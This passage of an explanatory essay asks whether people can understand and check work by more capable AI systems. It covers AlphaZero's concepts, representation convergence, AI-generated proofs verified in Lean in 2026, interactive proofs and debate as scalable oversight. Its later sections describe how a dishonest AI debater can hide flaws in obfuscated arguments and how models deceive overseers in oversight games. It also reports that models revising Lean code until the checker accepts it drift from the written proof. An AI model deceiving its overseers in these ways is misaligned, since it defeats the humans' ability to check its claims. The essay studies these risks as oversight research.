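Explaining the design takes more work. Suppose it has 30 parts, such as mirrors and lasers. A physicist can remove each part in turn and calculate how much sensitivity is lost, which takes 30 calculations. If some parts matter only in combination, testing every pair takes another 435, and testing every possible combination would take about a billion. A computer can do those calculations, but somebody still has to find the idea that explains the results. I expect physicists to explain such designs more often than chess players explain the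 longest endings, because the parts are familiar and many effects in optics depend on a few of them at a time.

This case also shows why it can be misleading to call a discovery incomprehensible soon after a machine makes it. A program that searches for designs can select one without producing a reason for the choice. If physicists are puzzled at first, that may be only because nobody has yet tried to explain the design.

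### Should we expect AI concepts to match ours?

How much people can learn from machines depends partly on whether machines use similar concepts to ours. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis says that many different kinds of mind should arrive at similar concepts, because the world itself makes some summaries useful. Suppose a lorry carries 1,000 apples across a bridge. Each apple has its own weight, but how far the bridge bends depends almost entirely on the total. A person, an alien or a neural network that had to predict the bending would do well to track that total.

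The argument is weaker for minds with different goals or abilities. Someone who wants to know which apples will bruise needs to know more than their total weight. And a machine that could easily track all 1,000 apples would have less need for a summary. So even if the hypothesis is right about basic concepts such as weight, a superintelligence might use finer distinctions that are useless to us because we can't keep track of them.

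AlphaZero is a good test case because it was trained without human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network with good accuracy. This is evidence for the hypothesis, but the later study with the grandmasters suggests that the network also contains concepts that people don't have.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks improve, they represent data in increasingly similar ways. Even models trained on pictures and models trained on text increasingly represent the same things as similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

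If human brains share that model of reality, better AI systems should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts this for larger models, models trained on a wider range of tasks, and models that combine text with other kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

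Researchers now dispute how much of the agreement between models is real. Larger models can look more alike by chance when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each offer 576 pairs, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304, giving the larger models four times as many chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the similarity expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards global similarity then largely disappeared, but models still increasingly agreed about which items are close neighbours.

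For example, one model might put "dog" at a distance of 1 from "wolf", 2 from "cat" and 3 from "lorry", while another puts them at 1, 10 and 500. The two models agree on the nearest neighbours but not on the overall layout. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that correcting a best-of-many score in this way can itself make the global trend disappear, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations.

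Even if the models converged fully, people might not be able to understand what they had learned. Most of these models learn from text and pictures that people made, so they may be converging on the human view of the world rather than the only accurate one. If greater ability does bring models closer to a single accurate view, the most capable models could end up with similar views that are far from ours. The most important evidence on whether AI could become incomprehensible comes from systems that are well above the human level and didn't learn mainly from people. AlphaZero is such a system, so it is better evidence here than any language model.

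### Concepts that have no words yet

People may also need new words to talk about what AI systems know. Schut and colleagues note that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like something familiar, because the words already stand for familiar ideas. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for adding to our vocabulary.

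Chess players already benefit from words of this kind. A fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. A beginner who learns the word can look for forks in any position, and can remember each one as a single chunk instead of as several pieces and squares. But a new word helps only if people can learn what it refers to. A name for AlphaZero's bishop concept would be useful if players who had studied examples of the concept could recognise it in new games and agreed about where it occurred.

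Recent work on language models offers some hope that much of their reasoning uses concepts for which people already have words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They measured how each pattern of activity inside the model affects the words it later produces, averaged over many contexts. This let them identify concepts that the model was ready to put into words, even if it hadn't yet. They call the set of patterns for these concepts the J-space.

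Once a concept such as "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it for many purposes, such as naming the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation, but it lost its more complex reasoning abilities. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space patterns in a band of layers in the middle of the network. Dehaene and Naccache's theory that a small part of the brain's mental activity becomes available for speech and deliberate thought inspired much of the work.

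If the results hold up, people could follow some of a language model's deliberate reasoning by reading the words associated with it. But the method is poorly suited to finding concepts that people lack, because it finds patterns through their effect on the model's words. An idea with no word of its own might appear as a mixture of familiar ones, or not at all. The J-space also plays little part in most of what the model does, including producing grammatical sentences and recalling simple facts.

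Language models are the AI systems most likely to think in terms of human words, since they learned from them. AlphaZero couldn't explain its concepts in words, so grandmasters had to learn them from examples. The same approach might work for a language model's concepts that have no words, if researchers could first find them and then set puzzles whose answers people can check.

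## What happened when AI proved theorems that mathematicians could not follow?

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can write out an argument, and in 2026 they began to prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to about mid-May. By November, software had certified as correct some proofs that leading mathematicians couldn't follow. This is the closest we have come to testing whether people can understand the work of a more capable mind. The readers were experts who wanted to understand the proofs, and in most cases they had the full text.

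### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations could break down by predicting that a smoothly moving fluid will reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for each solution.

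A much simpler equation shows what a blow-up is. Suppose a quantity u starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that du/dt = u². Then

u = 1/(1 − t).

If du/dt = u² and u starts at 1, then u is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and it has no finite value at time 1. If friction adds a term −2u to the equation, u shrinks when it starts at 1 but still blows up when it starts at 3. Real fluids have internal friction, called viscosity, and the question was whether it always prevents blow-up.

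OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, do not always have smooth solutions. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Its speed grows without bound in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this by far the most important proof yet from an AI model, if it held up. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

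About 10,000 copies of the model worked together on the proof. OpenAI had told some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they sometimes don't. One group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model that OpenAI had already released, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

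The written proof is 166 pages long, but the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) while working on the problem. Nobody will ever read that whole record, which would take more than 700 years without a break, at 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token.

The prize rules allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on one. The proof therefore leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with nothing pushing it.

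### The dispute over credit

According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year developing an approach that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found. On 15 August they used it to prove that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI says it later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

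Buckmaster and Alpöge kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He also said OpenAI had offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a rival. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It acknowledges that they were first to prove their Euler result, which uses an outside force, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

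Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that mathematicians worry about whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. If the model had picked up hints from the pair's drafts, its proof would be less impressive as an independent discovery and less likely to contain ideas that no human had thought of. OpenAI says the two teams' proofs differ significantly.

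### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It called them raw research data rather than finished papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one manuscript contained a sign error (a plus for a minus, or the reverse), which ruined a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That makes 17 of the 722, or 2.4 percent, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because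 hardly anyone had had time to read them. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean.

Opinions about the rest varied widely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable, with some serious errors among those that nobody has checked in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed it to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can judge how often the model succeeds or what kinds of problem it fails on.

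Three more results followed on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture from three dimensions to any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction. Another is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow any program must be at certain puzzles. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces of nature. Part of another Millennium problem is to prove that this theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI said it had a proof but kept the 1,147-page manuscript secret while a committee of five physicists examined it.

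Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Many mathematicians consider it the most important open question in mathematics. The same day, he and Buckmaster claimed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force.

| Result | Announced | Published material | Standing in late November 2026 |
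|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | 8 September | 166-page proof, Lean code | Few mathematicians doubt the theorem, but they have learned little from the proof |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Manuscripts, Lean code for about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn, others corrected, many unreviewed |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions | 26 October | The model's output | Experts still have to work out what it means |
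| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | The model's output | Experts still have to work out what it means |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Lean code on 10 November, the manuscript later that month | The committee accepts it, but a critic says it doesn't meet the prize's terms |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Four-page note, 17 million lines of Lean code | Lean's developers are confident in it, but its author can't fully explain it |
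| Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force | 20 November | 79-page paper, Lean code | The proof relies on a numerical certificate that the team hasn't released |

### What Lean establishes

A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. First they define an even number as one that equals r + r for some whole number r. Then they state the theorem for any even numbers a and b. If a is r + r and b is s + s, the proof has to supply a number whose double is a + b, and r + s will do. Lean checks that

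(r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)

follows from rules of arithmetic that someone has already proved from basic axioms. If the proof supplied r − s instead, Lean would reject it. An argument with OpenAI's sign error in it would have failed in the same way.

Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or whether anyone understands it. A model can try thousands of flawed arguments, but only an argument that passes the check counts. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisation that develops Lean ran his code through the checker and said it had "full confidence" in the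 proof.

A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. For instance, Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero by convention, so 5 − 7 = 0 is easy to prove. Someone who didn't know this could prove a theorem that meant something different from what they intended. A person also has to check that the code adds no axioms and never uses the command "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap. All this is usually far less work than reading the proof. In Alpöge's case, it means reading a statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

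The Yang–Mills result shows why this reading matters. On 10 November, the physicists announced that the Lean code corresponds to the first part of the prize problem. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, Mint reports in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description excludes the kind of existence that OpenAI proved.

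The excluded kind relies on an argument called compactness. From any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, you can select endlessly many that close in on some value, but this doesn't tell you what the value is or whether another selection would close in on a different one. A compactness argument for Yang–Mills theory would show that successive approximations close in on something, but not that it has the properties physicists need. Woit, a harsh critic, calls the whole announcement a publicity stunt, but people can check this objection against the published rules. Computer checking could not settle the objection because it is about what the theorem means.

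### Is the certified proof the one in the paper?

Even when Lean has certified the right theorem, the written proof that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can happen with a true statement from school algebra:

x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more.

They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof of this and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because when x is 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but a reader could have mistaken this for approval of the original argument.

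Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found two milder mismatches of this kind. The first is in a lemma about how rough the solution of a certain equation can be. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper's version requires m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version requires m + 5, so the code proves a weaker result than the one stated in the paper. The second is in an inequality about pressure. The Lean version includes a quantity that the paper's version lacks, and the code proves it by a different argument.

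They blame the way the AI produces the code. It keeps revising its Lean proof until the checker accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI will succeed only by finding another one.

The mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves it, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches also look small. The functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more is no obstacle, and people who translate proofs into Lean by hand often change details to make them easier to check. But we can't judge from two examples how much the proofs differ overall.

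Bastounis and colleagues also report a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but a patient expert, or an AI, could still compare one particular paper with its code.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's response that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the certified proof exists only as code, and a mathematician who spent months on the 166 pages to find out why the theorem is true would be studying an argument that nobody has certified. This would be harmless if people only wanted to know whether the theorem is true.

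### What mathematicians say they have understood

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans", and Buckmaster called it terribly written.

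Alpöge announced a proof that he does not fully understand. He chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". He warned in a footnote that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

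In the past, people could usually check a proof only by following its reasoning, so confirming a theorem also taught them why it was true. With Lean, a computer can check a proof even when nobody can explain why the theorem is true. People can still use the Navier–Stokes theorem without that explanation, for example by no longer trying to prove that a smooth force never causes a blow-up. The picture of a shrinking vortex also gives them at least a rough intuition for the theorem, but they cannot explain why the equations allow the vortex to keep speeding up.

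This matters because mathematicians cared less about the yes-or-no answer than about what they would learn by finding it. The answer alone won't change how engineers design aircraft. Buckmaster hoped that work on the problem would produce new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence and lift. A proof that nobody can explain gives the answer without those tools. Mathematicians have so far missed out on most of what they wanted, although NPR's headline that humanity learned nothing is an exaggeration.

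Many of them blamed the companies. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. More than 8,000 people signed a joint statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed out its result without taking the time to write it up properly or credit earlier work. OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and publishing results, though not on how fast to pursue them. A month later, the company withheld the Yang–Mills manuscript. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, another of Woit's posts, reported that the advisory group had called for its immediate release.

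After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company has promised workshops and conferences to help people understand the results, and better explanations and citations in future.

### Bad writing, great length or foreign ideas?

These proofs might be hard to follow because the AI explained them badly, because they are too long, or because they use ideas that don't fit the way humans think about mathematics. Only the last would be evidence for anything like McGinn's closure, because better writing would fix the first problem and the second comes from limits on people's time and memory.

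Bad writing is probably the main reason the Navier–Stokes paper is hard to follow. Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing", so he presumably believes people can understand its ideas. OpenAI told its agents to solve the problem and then had another model produce a proof that Lean would accept, and neither task requires clear prose. The company also hurried, publishing three days after the agents had finished.

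Buckmaster and Alpöge had a lot of help from AI in writing their own September results, which are on a closely related problem. Buckmaster admits that these were also rushed out and are not very well written, but he says the introduction contains all the key ideas. So AI can help produce a proof whose main ideas people can still pick out and state.

Length can't explain much here. At five pages a day, an expert would finish 166 pages in about five weeks, and mathematicians have coped with far longer proofs, such as the 10,000-page classification of the finite simple groups. The Yang–Mills manuscript would take nearly eight months at that rate, which is very demanding but possible.

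Length is the obvious explanation for why mathematicians could not follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds each, for eight hours a day, would take 16 years. Lean code spells out many steps that a textbook would skip, so an ordinary version might be much shorter. But Alpöge says the printed proof would be far too long for anyone to check. Unlike the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, it isn't known to be a huge list of cases, so somebody has a better chance of finding a structure that shortens it.

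There is little evidence so far of ideas foreign to human mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work grew out of an approach that two other people had found. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except its great complexity. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI did what a larger group of people could have done, and people should be able to understand the proof.

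The best evidence on the other side comes from the 722 manuscripts. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, posed some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. But a strange question can have an ordinary answer, and many papers by humans are also hard for colleagues to understand on first reading. Better evidence of ideas foreign to people would be a short, carefully written proof that specialists could check line by line but couldn't summarise.

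An AI could help tell these explanations apart by rewriting its own proofs. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into documents for human readers. If such documents let specialists explain a proof to each other, the problem was bad writing. If many different people and models tried and failed, but the same methods worked on other proofs of similar length, it would be more plausible that the proof relies on ideas foreign to mathematicians.

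### Earlier proofs that people struggled with

Mathematicians had relied on computers for proofs long before 2026. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and had a computer confirm that none of these could occur in a smallest map that needed a fifth colour. Many mathematicians found this unsatisfying, and some doubted that the program was right. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt with a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. Nobody has yet found a simple reason why four colours are enough.

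The doubts about the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that the usual way of stacking oranges packs them as tightly as possible, ended similarly. Thomas Hales announced the proof in 1998, and it depended on large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014.

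Both times, people devised the strategy and could explain it, and the computer only worked through the cases. Appel and Haken could tell an audience why checking their list would prove the theorem. In 2026 the AI systems also supplied much of the strategy, and no human author could lecture on how the Navier–Stokes proof works. This is new, so the four-colour theorem is a less reassuring precedent than it may seem.

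Human mathematicians have also written proofs that other experts couldn't follow. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted more than 500 pages in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Most number theorists couldn't make sense of them, and in 2018 two who had studied them closely said they contained a serious gap, which Mochizuki denied. A formal proof would at least have settled whether the theorem was true.

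Experts did come to understand Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved. He posted it in 2002 and 2003 in three papers that came to fewer than 70 pages and left out many details. Several teams took about three years to expand them into complete accounts, each hundreds of pages long. They could attend Perelman's lectures and ask him questions, and he had the same training as they did. Since even they needed that long, obscurity after a few months is weak evidence that people can't understand an AI's proof. If specialists work on the Navier–Stokes proof until 2030 with the best AI tutors available and still can't explain it to their students, bad writing will no longer be a convincing reason.

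## Can people check what they do not understand?

Mathematicians can rely on a theorem that Lean has certified even if nobody can explain it to them, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't have to know how someone else found the factors, or whether that person is honest. Adding two digits to the number being factored makes this kind of search roughly ten times as long but barely lengthens the multiplication.

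Many true claims have no obvious short proof. If a chess program claims that White can force a win, a full proof has to include White's answer to every reply Black could make. If Black has two sensible replies at each turn, a win in 30 moves contains 2³⁰, or about a billion, lines of play, which is too many for anyone to read. But a checker may be able to expose a false claim by asking the program questions until it can't answer.

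### Questioning a stronger mind

In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a much stronger prover, which may be lying. The questions must be designed so that a prover with a true claim can convince the checker, and a prover with a false claim will almost always fail, whatever it says.

The classic example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if one can be turned into the other by moving its dots around with the lines still attached. Six dots in a single ring and six dots in two separate triangles both have six lines, with two at every dot, but they are different graphs because moving the dots cannot split the ring in two. Larger graphs can be much harder to tell apart. With 20 dots in each, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the dots of one with the dots of the other. A prover can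 show that two graphs are the same by giving one matching in which the lines also match, but to show that they differ, it seems to need to rule out every matching.

Instead, the checker can do the following:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Redraw that graph with its dots in random places.
3. Show the drawing to the prover and ask which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ, a prover that can tell them apart will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so a bluffing prover can only guess. It has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance, (1/2)²⁰, of passing 20 rounds in a row.

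The checker ends up almost certain that the graphs differ but has no idea why. Asking the questions takes very little skill, but the checker must keep its coin flips secret, because a prover that could see them would pass every round even if the graphs were the same.

### How far a weak checker can reach

Around 1990, computer scientists proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a fast checker can confirm by tossing coins and questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins many board games, if the games can't go on too long. "Fast" and "modest" mean that the time or memory grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, instead of doubling with every extra item. For a problem of size 50, 50³ is 125,000,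 while 2⁵⁰ is more than a quadrillion.

A simpler case shows the main idea. Suppose a prover claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of 50 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The checker can't add up a quadrillion numbers, so it proceeds as follows:

1. The prover sends a short formula for how the total depends on the first input.
2. The checker puts 0 and then 1 into this formula and confirms that the two results add up to the claimed total.
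3. The checker picks a random number from one to a billion, puts it in place of the first input, and asks the prover to defend the result. Only 49 inputs remain.
4. After 50 rounds no inputs remain, and the checker calculates the last value itself.

If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false formula in the first round, because the true one would fail the second step. If the formulas contain no power higher than a cube, a false one can agree with the true one at no more than three points. The random number therefore leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, unless it lands on one of those points, which has a chance of at most three in a billion. Over 50 rounds, the chance that the false total is accepted is at most 150 in a billion.

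So people can check more than they could work out for themselves, or even read. But the theorem doesn't limit how much computation the prover needs, and a real superintelligence might be unable to answer the questions in any reasonable time. The claim also has to be precise enough to turn into arithmetic.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried to extend this idea to ordinary questions. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means helping people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

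In the chess example, one AI would choose White's moves and the other Black's. After 30 moves, the judge would see one finished game instead of a billion. If both sides play perfectly, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way. A judge who reads a single written answer, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only questions with short proofs, like the one about the factors of 8,051.

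Debate could work in much the same way on a large piece of software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes the code and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. They trace the function until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step, which depends on which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

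In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. The experiment involved no people or language. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. This showed that competition can direct a judge's attention to useful evidence, but a program looking at pixels is very different from a person listening to a clever speaker.

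### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the mistake in a false argument, but sometimes it can't, even when it knows there is one. Similarly, a computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If p is a prime number larger than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 can't be prime. A computer can find this remainder with about a dozen squarings, but the result doesn't reveal the factors, 83 and 97.

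A dishonest debater could still argue that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. The opponent can easily refute this by finding the factor 83. The same trick works much better with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Both debaters know that part of the argument is false, but neither knows which part, and the dishonest debater wins if the opponent challenges the wrong range.

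*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses this example to explain the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano don't think the example would defeat debate, since the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by debates in which people argued physics questions before human judges, because they found they could build a misleading argument of this kind for every question they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a plausible sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and so on.

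If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a dishonest debater can falsely claim that one contains a hidden flaw, and that claim will look much the same to the judge as a true one.

The original theorem avoids the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only what the debaters have the computing power to verify. They also noted that experts are often right to be confident about things they could never justify to a layperson step by step. For example, a chess master may judge a position reliably but be unable to defend that judgment move by move.

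### Asking for odds instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question a person can answer. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error, but only if it gets the direction of the error right.

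Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. On average it earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it.

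The method works only if an honest prover can answer all of its own sub-claims and can find an argument that doesn't depend too much on any few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this second condition stability. If each sub-claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. A 5 percent chance of error in each study then means at most a 20 percent chance that the majority claim is wrong. But in a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. Even a 0.1 percent chance of error per step could mean a 10 percent chance that the conclusion fails.

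If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the honest prover loses. This is the safer mistake, but it means the method does badly with long chains of deduction. Those are common in mathematics, where people can use Lean instead.

The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator needs far more computing power as the number of sub-claims grows. One factor in the amount of computation rises from 32,768 with five sub-claims to more than a billion with ten. The theory is itself hard to check. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

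A newer method, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), extends the guarantee to every question. The critic can either win at once by showing that the prover's argument is too fragile, or choose a sub-claim to challenge. Suppose the prover lists two thirds of the papers in a field as supporting its claim, when at most half do. Then it has misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers on its list, so a critic who checks one of the listed papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie.

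If the dispute about that paper has to be split up in the same way, and so on for five levels, the chance of catching the prover in one debate falls to one in 1,024, and it would take about 3,000 debates to be 95 percent sure of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better unless it assumes something about how human judgment works. All of these theorems assume that the person who answers the last question gets it right.

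### Experiments on oversight

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested judges who heard debates between AIs that could read a text the judges couldn't see. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate, because persuasion helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

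The debaters in that experiment had information the judge lacked. Results are less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters can see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to a summary in a later study.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it, and calculated ratings from the results, as in chess. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability. The estimates allowed for oversight in stages where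 that helped, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next.

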